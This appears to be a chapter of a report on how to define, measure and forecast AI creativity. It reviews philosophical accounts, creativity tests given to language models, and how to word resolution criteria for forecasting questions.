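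Runco (2025), in his review of *The Hard Problems of AI*, gives an example that counts against judging creativity by the product alone. One student hands in a very polished assignment that a chatbot wrote. Another finds the problem and works out a solution alone, but hands in something rougher. A teacher who looks only at the product gives the chatbot's work the higher mark, though Runco would say the second student put far more creativity into the assignment.

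The example shows that people care about process when they assess a person. It shows that the student who submitted the chatbot's essay was uncreative, but not that the essay itself is. A conclusion about machines requires an argument that some particular process is essential to creativity, and philosophers most often choose intentional action.

### Whether creativity requires intention

Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, use "intentional agency condition" for the claim that only someone acting on consciously held goals can be creative. They reject the condition but present the case for it fairly. The philosopher Berys Gaut asks us to imagine walking through a studio and accidentally knocking over paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original painting. The painting meets the standard definition of creative, yet nobody would call the person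 who spilled the paint creative. Gaut also denies that a tree is creative when it grows an elegant canopy, because a tree has no beliefs or desires and so isn't acting at all.

Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes also argue that calling people creative is a form of praise. Praise makes sense only for something people are responsible for, and they are not responsible for what they did without meaning to. Paul and Stokes add that when we ask people why they called someone creative, they tend to talk about how the person did it. Together, these arguments explain why the spilled paint doesn't count as creative, which Amabile's definition cannot explain.

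Pearson and his co-authors reply that the arguments rest on claims about what people would naturally say, and that people now talk differently. Some philosophers call generative AI creative while explicitly denying that it has intentions. To see whether the wider public is moving the same way, Pearson and his co-authors counted uses of "creative AI" in Google's digitised books and in online news, and compared them with uses of phrases such as "creative painter". "Creative AI" rises sharply in the books from about 2017, and has also risen recently in the news.

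These counts are weak evidence, and Pearson and his co-authors call them only suggestive. The phrase may occur in a sentence denying that AI is creative. It may also name a kind of product, just as "creative software" means software for designers, not software that is itself creative. Both sets of counts stop in 2022. A survey cited in the same paper gives the other side some support, since people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together. Even if usage had clearly changed, a defender of the condition could say that people were now making a mistake. Pearson and his co-authors admit that they haven't disproved this, though they think a theory of creativity should explain how people use the word instead of calling so much of that usage wrong.

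Their other argument, which doesn't depend on counting phrases, is that Gaut's example wrongly treats anything unintended as an accident. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan has shown that a result can be neither intended nor accidental. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, the notes harmonise. That is no accident, because somebody tuned the guitar, but the guitar doesn't intend anything. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way. Langland-Hassan thinks that songwriters also produce a good deal that is neither consciously planned nor a fluke.

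Pearson and his co-authors propose that to call something creative is to infer that it can produce new and valuable things repeatedly, and not at random. The person who spilled the paint lacks this ability, as a second spill would show. Intention seemed essential because it is good evidence of the ability, but so are other things, such as a record of repeated success or a capacity to change course when something goes wrong. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but *Wuthering Heights* took planning and many smaller creative feats, so we can infer that she could have written another.

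The proposal deals less well with praise. Pearson and his co-authors replace praise with approval, which we can give to a machine without thinking that it deserves credit. Someone who thinks that calling a machine "creative" gives it credit will not accept this replacement.

A question writer can use the ability account without settling what "creative" really means. It excludes a system that produces one striking poem in a million attempts, and anyone can test it by giving a system a series of new tasks. The intention condition is easier to test if the intention need not be conscious. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may attribute goals to a system whenever this helps us predict its behaviour. On that reading, an observer can look for goal-directed behaviour, and a forecaster can predict when it will appear. The question writer therefore has to specify whether the intention must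 be conscious.

### Artificial and authentic creativity

Runco distinguishes two kinds of creativity. He accepts that AI may produce original and effective things, and calls this artificial creativity. Authentic creativity also requires authenticity (honest self-expression) and intentionality (mindful choice). He argues that AI has no self to express and doesn't choose mindfully. He adds that people often find their own problems because something interests them, whereas AI produces hypotheses only when prompted.

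Runco's best argument for the distinction is that psychologists want to explain creativity and help people become more creative, so they need to know how it happens. He compares this to the old question of whether submarines can swim. If all that matters is getting from one place to another, a submarine does what a swimmer does, but nobody could teach a child to swim by describing a submarine. Similarly, a teacher may learn very little from a language model's good poem about how to help a pupil write one.

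That is a good reason for psychologists to have two terms, but a weaker reason to say that only one of them is real creativity, since helicopters fly even though they don't fly the way birds do. Runco also describes the argument that if AI can satisfy the standard definition, then on the process view the definition must have been too liberal and needs changing. This should worry forecasters, because someone who reasons like this each time a machine meets the criteria will never have to say that a machine is creative. A question based on the process view therefore needs criteria that nobody can revise after the forecasts are in.

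The two terms help with forecasting because they separate a question about output from a question about the self. Runco thinks that artificial creativity has already arrived and that AI isn't capable of authentic creativity, so on his account there is no date to forecast for either. Finding problems falls between the two. A forecaster could ask whether a system will, by a given year, take up and solve a research problem that no person set for it. The forecaster would have to specify, in the wording of the question, whether a general instruction to "look for something interesting" counts as setting the problem.

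### What observers would say

In 2012 Simon Colton and Geraint Wiggins, who both work on creative software, defined their field without referring to a machine's inner life. Roughly, a system qualifies if unbiased observers would call its behaviour creative. They were defining a field of research rather than creativity in general, but their approach suits forecasters, who can ask people whether a system's behaviour is creative instead of arguing about it. Unlike Amabile's view, it lets observers consider how a system behaves as well as what it produces.

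Much depends on what "unbiased" means. Some experiments suggest that people rate art lower when they believe AI made it. Hiding the source would prevent this, but observers then couldn't consider how the work was made, which some people think they need to know to judge creativity. *Human Creativity and AI* (Xie, 2025) describes a similar proposal, that we have reason to call an AI creative if its work fools human observers. This test would favour good imitations, and an AI that made something unlike any human work might fail it.

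An observer-based forecast also depends on how observers will use the word, which Ben-Tal expected to change. This is a defect if the writer wants to know what machines will do rather than what people will say.

Even people who work with AI currently mean different things by "creative". Wingström, Hautala and Lundman (2022), in *Redefining Creativity in the Era of AI?*, interviewed 26 computer scientists and 26 new media artists in Finland in 2020. The most common element in their definitions was the ability to create or invent something new, mentioned by 22 people. Fourteen mentioned combining existing ideas or information, and 14 described creativity as part of being human. Ten of the scientists said that a creative outcome has to be useful or valuable, but none of the artists did, and some of them objected to the idea. Since usefulness is half of the standard definition, artists given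 a questionnaire with that definition would have to use a meaning different from their own.

The same people disagreed about whether AI can be creative. Twelve said it can be creative by itself, 12 said it can be creative only with a human, and 16 doubted or rejected the idea. The other 12 gave ambiguous answers. Some of the disagreement clearly came from different definitions of "creative". One scientist said AI isn't creative because it can't recognise a discovery, and an artist said it can't be creative if creativity has to do with self-consciousness. Others would call AI creative if an audience found its work creative.

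The answer "only with a human" also leaves unclear who the maker is. One artist called work with AI "co-creativity" because it produces things that could not exist without the tool. A pianist and a piano are also co-creative by that standard, which leaves nothing to forecast. Wingström and colleagues spoke to a small group of people who all already used or developed AI, before today's image generators and chatbots existed. Opinions on AI may well be split differently now.

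### Which meanings allow a date

Suppose a question requires a machine to do work of a certain standard and also to have some inner state, such as a conscious intention. Let B be the event that a machine does such work by 2035, and let S be the claim that a machine doing such work would have the inner state. Then

P(creative by 2035) = P(B) × P(S | B)

Two forecasters might both put B at 90%, so they expect to see exactly the same things. If one gives S a probability of 5% and the other gives it 90%, their answers are 4.5% and 81%. Everyone can check B in 2035, and if no machine has done the work, the answer is no. But if one has, nobody can rule that the answer is yes, because nothing they have observed settles S. The two forecasts differ because of a philosophical disagreement that waiting will not resolve.

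Boden describes people who hold this kind of view about computers and would not call one really creative even if it produced music as highly valued as Beethoven's Ninth. Their answer to whether a computer will ever be creative is "never", and it can't be tested as a forecast because no performance could count against it. Boden set the question aside as philosophical, though in 2000 she told readers who thought that computers can't really be creative that she agreed with them (Boden (2000), in *State of the art*).

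Scientists may someday agree on a test for consciousness. S would then be checkable, and a forecaster could predict when a machine would pass it. Until then, the closest question a forecaster can ask is about opinion, such as what share of philosophers will say in 2035 that some AI has conscious intentions.

The table sets out what each meaning would require of a forecasting question.

| Meaning of "creative" | Event that would satisfy it | Could an observation settle it? | Is a forecast possible? |
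|---|---|---|---|
| New to the maker | A program makes an apt comparison that its training data did not contain | Yes, if someone can search the data | Yes, with access to the data |
| New to history | A program's design wins a patent | Yes, unless an earlier case turns up | Yes, for a stated field; Boden's chip is already one case |
| Combining ideas | A program links two familiar ideas, and named judges find the link apt | Yes, by asking the judges | Yes |
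| Exploring a style | A program makes new work in an existing style, and named experts rate it highly | Yes, by asking the experts | Yes |
| Changing the rules of a style | Artists or scientists adopt a way of working that a program made possible | Yes, perhaps decades later, if someone rules that the change was fundamental | Yes, with a distant deadline |
| Original and effective product | A program's work is new to a named group and meets a stated norm | Yes | Yes |
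| Creative ability | A program produces new and valuable work in most of a series of fresh tasks | Yes, by repeated trials | Yes |
| Goal-directed intention | A program changes its approach when something blocks the work it is making | Yes | Yes, though current systems may already qualify |
| Finding problems | A program takes up and solves a problem that no person set | Yes, once the writer defines "set" | Yes |
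| Observers' judgement | Most of a named group call a program's behaviour creative | Yes, by asking them | Yes, but the answer also depends on how they use the word |
| Conscious intention or honest self-expression | A program consciously means to make its work, or expresses a self | No, without an agreed test for inner states | No, only a forecast of what people will believe |

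## Choosing a measure, and how the choice changes the verdict

Once a question writer has chosen a meaning, such as work that is original and effective, they need a proxy that somebody can count or score. Researchers have tried at least six kinds of proxy on AI systems, and the results conflict even for a single model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is a convenient example because several research groups tested it with different measures.

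### Divergent-thinking tests

Divergent thinking means coming up with many different answers to an open-ended problem. In the best-known test of it, the Alternative Uses Task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork. A scorer can count the uses or rate how original, varied, or detailed they are (Wenger and Kenett, 2025, *We're Different, We're the Same*).

Counting the uses listed for an object is a poor way to compare people with machines. In *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (2026), GPT-4o produced 43.8 uses on average and people produced 15.6. The people had three minutes for each object and spoke their ideas aloud, so their score depended partly on how fast they could talk.

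Most researchers therefore compare originality. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 language models in early 2025. They requested up to 100 uses at a time, scored the answers with the automatic service OpenScoring, and ranked the scores against those of 151 people. Every model beat the average person, and GPT-4o did best, at about the 78th percentile. But only 3 of the 1,061 responses reached the top 10% of human scores, compared with about 106 if the models' scores had been spread out like people's.

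The models may have had more outstanding ideas than the shortage of top scores indicates. The paper's counts for each model, mostly 56 or 112, suggest that a "response" is a whole list of uses for one object. A long list rarely has an extreme average, because dull ideas offset brilliant ones, so a model could have many outstanding ideas without any of its lists getting a top score.

The same researchers also ran the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or model names ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A computer represents each word as a vector (a list of numbers) based on the words that appear near it in a huge collection of text. The score is

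DAT = 100 × the average of (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)) over all pairs of words

Words that people use in similar contexts have vectors that point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine is close to 1. A list of unrelated words has lower cosines and therefore gets a high score. On this test GPT-4o was only at the 43rd percentile of 8,907 people and OpenAI's o3-mini was at the 36th, although these two models had come first and second on alternative uses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from the 49th percentile to the 78th when the researchers named the test in their request.

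A high score on this task doesn't require anything most people would call creativity. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote a simple program that picks words by their distance from one another. It scored 94.1, while people averaged 78.4 and language models 81.1. The task rewards only originality, but the standard definition of creativity also requires effectiveness. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) used a version that also requires every word to be relevant to a given cue. Smaller model families often scored as the most creative, while more advanced families gave more relevant but less novel words.

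Results on these tests have also changed direction over time. In 2024, *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* reported that GPT-4 was more original than people on these two tasks and a third. Another researcher had reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored at the 83rd percentile on word distance, but in 2025 Haase and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored far lower. They took this as a sign that progress had stalled, although GPT-4 and GPT-4o are different models. By 2026, a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had the highest word-distance score of the 55 models that Schapiro and colleagues tested.

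### Judging the work itself

A list of words or uses is weak evidence of whether a model can write a good story. To measure that, researchers can have experts rate finished work, as Amabile proposed. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which stories by language models passed a set of creative-writing tests 3 to 10 times less often than stories by professional writers.

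More recent ratings of ideas, as opposed to finished stories, favour the models. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), raters found the models' ideas more original, more useful and more worthy of investment than people's. When the ideas started from users' needs, those from every model were rated more original than people's, including those from GPT-4o and the newer o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. However, the raters found people's ideas more feasible. The models' ideas were therefore more effective if "effective" means useful, but less effective if it means feasible, and the standard definition doesn't specify which. Raters also have to guess how well an idea would work in practice, whereas readers of a story can judge the finished work.

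In a blind comparison, judges choose between human and machine work without knowing which is which. This removes prejudice against AI, and judges often find it easier to choose between two passages than to score each one. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training compete against three language models at imitating 50 critically acclaimed authors. When the models had only instructions and examples in their prompts, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. The researchers then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on those authors' complete works, and the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of cases. The 131 lay judges preferred the AI writing both before and after fine-tuning.

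The experts' verdict therefore depended on how the researchers had prepared the models, and for prompted models the verdict also depended on who was judging. A larger comparison, *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), found a similar split between 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers. For prompted models, the odds that a trained reader would choose the human excerpt were six to eight times the odds of choosing the AI's. General readers judging writing quality chose the AI excerpt in 50% to 62% of trials, depending on the model.

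Both experiments used imitation as the task. They are good evidence about whether a model can work within an existing style, but a writer who invented a new style would have done badly. Readers may also prefer a passage because it is smoother or easier to follow, so a question writer who cares about originality should have the judges assess originality separately.

### Automatic novelty scores

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to score novelty by computer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, compared four ways of doing this:

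- The Creativity Index measures how much of a text consists of phrases that don't appear in a large collection of web text.
- Perplexity measures how unexpected each word is to a language model that is predicting the text.
- Syntactic templates are common sequences of parts of speech, such as article, noun, verb, and a text that contains fewer of them has more varied sentences.
- In "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model rates the work against written criteria.

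To test these metrics, Lu and colleagues assembled pairs of sets, one of which was supposed to be more creative than the other. For creative writing, they used 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models. For problem-solving, they compared unconventional uses of household tools with conventional ones. For research, they used 513 papers that a 2024 machine-learning conference accepted and 513 that it rejected, matched on reviewers' scores for soundness and presentation. In each cell below, the set labelled as more creative comes first.

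| Metric | Film plots (human v. model) | Solutions (unconventional v. conventional) | Papers (accepted v. rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index (higher is more creative) | 0.72 v. 0.53 | 0.76 v. 0.75 | 0.71 v. 0.71 |
| Perplexity (higher is more creative) | 7.03 v. 7.36 | 13.98 v. 14.11 | 8.62 v. 8.50 |
| Texts with a common template (lower is more creative) | 77.3% v. 96.7% | 38.7% v. 31.9% | 54.6% v. 63.2% |
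| Language model's rating (higher is more creative) | 2.69 v. 2.02 | 3.02 v. 2.60 | 2.84 v. 2.85 |

No metric clearly separated the sets in all three fields. The Creativity Index did so only for film plots, probably because it detects unusual phrasing, and a new idea can be expressed in ordinary words. Perplexity barely separated any of the sets, and it ranked the plots in the opposite order from the other three metrics. Templates ranked the solutions in the wrong order and the papers in the right one, but a related measure of how repetitive the grammar is ranked the papers in the wrong order.

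The language model's ratings matched human judgement poorly on individual works, although they look best in the table. When Lu and colleagues counted a plot as creative only if the model gave it at least 4 out of 5 for both logic and originality, just 3 of the 150 human plots qualified, and the classification was 51% accurate, about the same as chance. For the papers, the correlation between the model's scores for "contribution" and the reviewers' was 0.159, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The highest correlation with any model was 0.234. About a fifth of the verdicts on solutions contradicted each other when the researchers changed "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question.

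The Creativity Index's settings also affected the size of the gap. With one collection of reference text, human plots led by 0.18 when the researchers used five-word phrases, but by only 0.05 when they averaged over lengths from five to eleven words. A forecasting question that named the index but not the phrase length could let its judge determine the answer by choosing the length.

Lu and colleagues labelled every human film plot creative and every machine plot uncreative, because earlier research had found the machine plots less varied and worse paced. A metric that only recognised machine-written text would therefore do very well on the film plots. It would also keep rating machine plots uncreative however much they improved, so a forecaster couldn't use it to tell when machines had become creative. The labels in all three fields are also imperfect. When annotators compared 30 random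 pairs from each field, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time, so even a perfect metric might not match every label.

Music has similar difficulties. Rossignol and colleagues cite a study with more than 15,000 human comparisons of AI-generated clips. In that study, a widely used automatic score agreed with listeners' preferences only when the researchers computed it from certain representations of the sound.

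### Diversity across many outputs

The measures so far mostly score each answer separately. Someone who asks a model for ten story ideas may find each one original and still notice that they are all alike. To measure this similarity, researchers collect many answers to the same prompt, turn them into vectors and calculate the average distance between them.

Wenger and Kenett gave three divergent-thinking tests to 102 people and 22 language models. For the main comparison they kept seven models from different developers, including GPT-4o, so that closely related models wouldn't make the group look more uniform than it was. Individually, the models were at least as original as people, but as a group they gave answers that were much more alike than people's.

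The models have since become more alike. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. The average distance between different developers' models on the Alternative Uses Task fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the calculation 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and the trend was downward every time.

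Patel and colleagues suggest that language models are becoming less creative. That follows if creativity means diversity across a group, but the answers could also be converging because each model has got better at finding the same good ideas. A random word generator would produce very diverse answers, so a researcher who measures diversity also needs to check quality.

A model can do very well on an individual test and still repeat itself from one test to the next. In experiments by Schapiro and colleagues, GPT-5.4 included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists of unrelated words, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 put "justice" in all 40 of its lists. They also compared five models before and after instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests. The average word-distance score rose from 77.4 to 81.4, but the number of different words a model used across 40 lists fell from 296 to 97. Whether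 instruction tuning brings creative AI closer therefore depends on which of these two measures is used.

The right comparison also depends on whether the model is standing in for many people or for one. Forty lists from one model will look repetitive beside forty lists from forty people, but one person writing forty lists in a row might repeat words too. Comparing the model with many people makes sense if the worry is that millions of users will get the same ideas. To judge whether a model is as inventive as a single writer, one person's repeated attempts would be a fairer comparison.

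### Verified discoveries

Mathematics and science offer a measure that depends less on taste. A mathematical proof is either correct or not, and a computer can check every step if it is written in a formal language. An experiment can confirm a scientific prediction, though that may take years. Specialists then search the literature to see whether the result is new. This measure suits historical novelty but does not cover creativity in the arts.

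Haase and colleagues cite several open problems in mathematics that researchers have used AI to solve, including work on colouring the plane. As with "Nobel-level" discoveries, the verdict depends on how people and AI divided the work, so a question writer has to specify whether people may choose the problem, design the search or turn the output into a proof.

The verdict also depends on the size of the problem. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey estimated that AI was decades away from solving a Millennium Prize problem, although it had already helped solve lesser open problems. Their estimate may now be badly out of date, but it shows how imprecise the term "open problem" is.

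Discoveries can also mislead because developers announce their successes and rarely count their failures. One correct proof may come from a system that works reliably or from one that succeeded once in a thousand attempts. The number of attempts doesn't matter if the question is whether AI has ever made a discovery, but it is essential if the question is about creative ability.

### Opposite verdicts on similar systems

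The table below collects these results. Most of the systems date from 2024 or 2025, and GPT-4o was among those tested in the first six rows. The last column shows where the systems differ.

| Measure | Compared with | Result | Do the systems pass? | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alternative uses | People with three minutes per object | 43.8 v. 15.6 | Yes | GPT-4o |
| Originality of alternative uses | Average person | 78th percentile | Yes | GPT-4o |
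| Originality of alternative uses | Top 10% of people | 3 of 1,061 responses | No | 14 models, including GPT-4o |
| Distance between ten words | Average person | 43rd percentile | No | GPT-4o |
| Ratings of ideas for originality | People's ideas | Models rated higher | Yes | GPT-4o and others, some newer |
| Diversity across a group | 102 people | Models' answers more alike | No | Seven models, including GPT-4o |
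| Blind choice by experts | Trained writers | Human writing preferred in 82.7% of cases | No | Three prompted models |
| Blind choice by experts | Trained writers | AI writing preferred in 62% of cases | Yes | Fine-tuned models, unlike the row above |
| Creativity Index of film plots | Plots by people | 0.53 v. 0.72 | No | Models from an earlier dataset |
| New results in mathematics | Earlier published work | Some open problems solved | Yes, if people may help | Various AI systems |

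Suppose two forecasters accept every figure in this table. One takes "creative" to mean more original than the average person at thinking of uses for a fork, and says that AI was creative by early 2025. The other requires a group of models to be as varied as a group of people. Patel and colleagues found that models are moving away from that target, and extending their trend in a straight line would only take the models further from it. She might reasonably answer that creative AI is decades away, or that it won't arrive unless developers start training for variety.

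### Which people to compare with

Anyone measuring "human-level" creativity also needs to choose which humans to compare models with. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared language models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people on the word-distance test. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people.

A model can do better than most people and still fall short of the average of the top half, which is well above the middle of the whole group. If human scores follow a bell curve, the targets are as follows.

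| Average of | Share of people a model has to outscore | Did any model do it? |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 50% | Yes, several |
| Top half | about 79% | No |
| Top quarter | about 90% | No |
| Top tenth | about 96% | No |

The bell curve is only an approximation, but it fits another result in the same study. When the researchers raised the setting that makes GPT-4's word choice more random, the model's average score was higher than 72% of human scores. On a bell curve, that would be below the average of the top half.

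Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues selected these top groups by their scores on the test itself, not by profession, and had no information about people's jobs. Some people in the top tenth were probably lucky with their ten words and would score lower if they took the test again. Luck had little effect on the models' scores, because the researchers averaged 500 responses from each model. A fairer comparison would retest the top people, or compare them with the best of each model's lists. But the existing comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether a model typically does as well as the most successful human attempts.

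Even the human average varies between studies. Schapiro and colleagues used an average of 78.4 on the word-distance test. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, used 80.86, from 26,585 people in 159 countries or regions. A model that scored 80 would be above the first average but below the second. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, since many researchers count only the first seven valid words and Zhuo and colleagues describe using all ten. Patel and colleagues also cite a study of 9,198 people that found humans slightly ahead of language models on average, the opposite of what many other studies report. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes such contradictions mostly to differences in method. It also calls the usual human-machine comparison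 oversimplified, and divides people into more and less creative groups.

To compare a machine with professionals, researchers have to recruit people for their training or published work, as Chakrabarty and Dhillon did. The 50 acclaimed authors in their study provided the styles to imitate but did not compete, so a win over the trained writers doesn't show that a machine can write as well as those acclaimed authors. Comparison with the best in the world is even harder in the arts, where there is no equivalent of beating the top Go player. A verified discovery comes closest to such a comparison because nobody had made it before, although sometimes that is because nobody had tried.

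### Criteria for choosing

The first criterion should be construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the intended quality. Evidence that creativity tests have it is thin even in people. According to Schapiro and colleagues, scores on the word-distance test correlate at about 0.32 to 0.51 with scores on the Alternative Uses Task. Alternative Uses scores correlate at only about 0.17 to 0.22 with people's reports of their own creative achievements. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in reported achievement (0.22² ≈ 0.05).

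A test that works for people may still fail for machines, so Schapiro and colleagues checked several of them on language models. They compared each test score, X, with performance on a creative task, Y, in two ways:

validity = r(X, Y)

specificity = r(X, Y − Ŷ)

Here r is the correlation and Ŷ is the performance predicted from the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Specificity therefore shows whether a creativity test can predict anything that general ability doesn't. On a writing benchmark where users vote for the better answer, the word-distance test had a validity of 0.49 and a specificity of 0.39. Those figures are respectable because general ability already has a correlation of 0.87 with the votes, so even a test that predicted the votes perfectly could have a specificity of only √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49.

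The Remote Associates Test, which involves finding one word that connects three others (such as "cheese" for cottage, Swiss and cake), did worse. It predicted writing performance, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for general ability. None of the tests significantly predicted how diverse a model's outputs were. The word-distance test looked even better on two other writing benchmarks, but both use language models to judge the writing, and Lu and colleagues found such judges unreliable. A question writer could make a case for using word distance as a rough proxy for a model's creative writing, but not for creativity in general.

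The measure also needs room above current scores. When AI will beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Task is no longer a forecasting question, since every model Haase and colleagues tested had already done it. Scores can also level off below the maximum. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models and found that larger ones got higher word-distance scores, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The test still allowed higher scores, since the word-picking program had reached 94.1. They found a similar pattern when models summarised the plots of real films from their titles and release years. However, that task may penalise knowledge, since a larger model is more likely to remember what happens in the film.

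Developers can also train a model on the test, deliberately or by accident. Haase and colleagues suspect that the Alternative Uses Task is common in training data, which would help explain why models consistently do well on it. A list of distant words is easy to memorise, and "quasar" may be a memorised answer. Rossignol and colleagues hope that developers will use their proposed measures of musical creativity as training targets. A higher score might then show only that the system has learned to satisfy the formula. Rossignol and colleagues recognise the same danger in checklists written by experts. Testing with new, unpublished prompts reduces this risk.

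Finally, someone has to be able to apply the measure on the resolution date, perhaps ten or twenty years away. Haase and colleagues scored their tests through a website and an online service, either of which could close or change its method. A commercial language model used as the judge may be unavailable within a few years. The file of word vectors used in the word-distance test is safer because anyone can keep a copy, along with the prompts and the human scores.

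Blind comparison with newly commissioned human work is probably the best of these measures for original and effective writing. The organiser can set fresh tasks and recruit stronger writers if the machines start to win, and the method doesn't depend on any company's software. But it is expensive, and someone has to agree in advance to fund it. Whoever writes the question also has to specify who will judge and whether fine-tuned systems may enter, because each of those choices alone has already reversed the result.

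## Writing the question and its resolution criteria

After picking a meaning and a measure, a question writer still has to decide exactly what would count. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote a popular question about creative AI on Manifold, a prediction site where people bet play money, titled *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie ...?* His example prompt requests a two-hour film that crosses Star Trek with Star Wars. The film should be more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production, though "pretty good" is enough. In April 2026, traders put the chance at 26%.

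What that 26% means depends on several choices, including which systems count. "An AI" might be a single model, or several programs that divide up the script, pictures and sound. Alexander includes systems that the public can't use, as long as someone confirms that they exist. A question limited to the top developers needs more than a list of today's companies, because a newcomer may overtake them. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, counts a lab as "leading" if, within the last two years, it carried out a training run (the computation that produces a model) at least a hundredth the size of the largest ever at that time.

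The writer also has to limit human help. A person can write the prompt, pick the best of many results and edit it. A prompt may be one sentence or a complete screenplay, so its length needs a cap. *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success?* requires AI to produce at least 99% of the script, dialogue and core creative content, but nobody knows how to measure 99% of a film's narrative choices. A rule that nobody may change anything after the software starts is easier to check, though it excludes some films that most people would call AI-made.

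Picking the best result makes a large difference. If a system makes a good film once in 100 attempts, the chance of at least one good film in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts and over 99% for 500. A question that accepts one success will therefore tend to resolve as yes much earlier than one that requires a system to succeed most of the time. The success rate affects the cost too. *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able to accurately follow ...?* requires the AI to be open to the public and to cost less than about $100 per film. At $100 per attempt and one good film in 100, each good film costs about $10,000, so the writer should specify whether the budget includes the failures.

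The writer has to describe the product (a feature film with sound, say, and not a two-minute trailer), set a quality threshold and name a source of evidence. The popular questions that McCaslin and colleagues collected vary a lot in how they handle evidence. One is about whether Americans will come to see AI as a bigger threat to human survival than climate change, and its writer planned to decide subjectively unless a poll turned up. A Metaculus question about whether AI can read a novel and answer questions about it is far stricter. The AI needs 90% accuracy, or a score above the human baseline, on a benchmark that tests deep comprehension, and its training data must not include plot summaries. One way to prove this would be to show that all the training data is older than the novels.

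Even a date needs careful wording. McCaslin and colleagues recorded the title of Alexander's question as beginning "In 2028", but it now begins "In early 2028", which could move the deadline by most of a year. The writer should also plan in case the source of evidence disappears. Metaculus will annul its question about robot footballers if the RoboCup organisation, which has to announce the result, ceases to exist without a successor. Another Metaculus question, on limits to computing capacity in the United States before 2050, provides for the break-up of the country. The definition of a leading lab depends on data about training runs, which *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* warns might not be available in the future.

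### Three dates for one phrase

The choice between feasibility and adoption can move a date by decades. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of an AI capability into three stages. In the first, the capability exists, probably inside the company that developed it. In the second, operational deployment, it is part of widely used products or ways of working. In the third, societal transformation, it measurably affects things like productivity, jobs or national security.

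"AI will write novels" could refer to several different events. Suppose a lab's unreleased model writes a publishable novel in 2028, publishers regularly sell such novels by 2034, and novelists' incomes fall measurably by 2045. Forecasters who answered 2028, 2034 and 2045 would all have been right about the event they had in mind. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045.

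A writer can't work out the later dates by adding a standard delay to the first. Productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that this is a reliable guide to AI, because software spreads almost instantly over the internet (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and a sufficiently capable AI might help to deploy itself. The writer therefore has to ask about each stage separately. The film markets partly do this. Alexander's is about existence, while public access and a $100 limit bring a question closer to deployment, though people might still not use a cheap product, and box-office success also requires an audience.

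AI Impacts asked when specific tasks would become feasible, which can be before any AI system can do them. Grace and colleagues told respondents to count a task as feasible if a lab with as many resources as any "could implement it" within a year of deciding to, and to ignore whether any lab would decide to. This definition is a good model for other writers because it specifies who has to be able to implement the task and how quickly, and it keeps guesses about business strategy out of the answer. Respondents gave at least even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to produce a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new work, without having to consider whether any lab would risk a lawsuit to do it.

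The definition sets no limit on cost, and the best-resourced labs can spend billions of dollars. It also doesn't settle whether one convincing song is enough. "Could" is vague too, since it covers both a 95% and a 30% chance that a lab succeeds within the year.

The greatest difficulty is resolving the question, because if no lab tries, nobody can observe whether one would have succeeded. This hardly matters in an unscored survey. In a tournament, the question writer has to either wait for a demonstration, which makes the date later, or ask experts to judge what a lab could have done.

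### Six ways a question can fail

*Best practices for question writing*, part of the AI Forecasting Dictionary, describes six common failings. The most obvious is ambiguity, and the guide's examples are "AGI" and "hardcoded knowledge". Many terms for creative work are ambiguous too. One question in *AI safety forecasting questions* is when the "first high quality AI written scientific textbook" will appear. Readers could disagree about "high quality", and also about "AI written" if a professor had corrected the equations.

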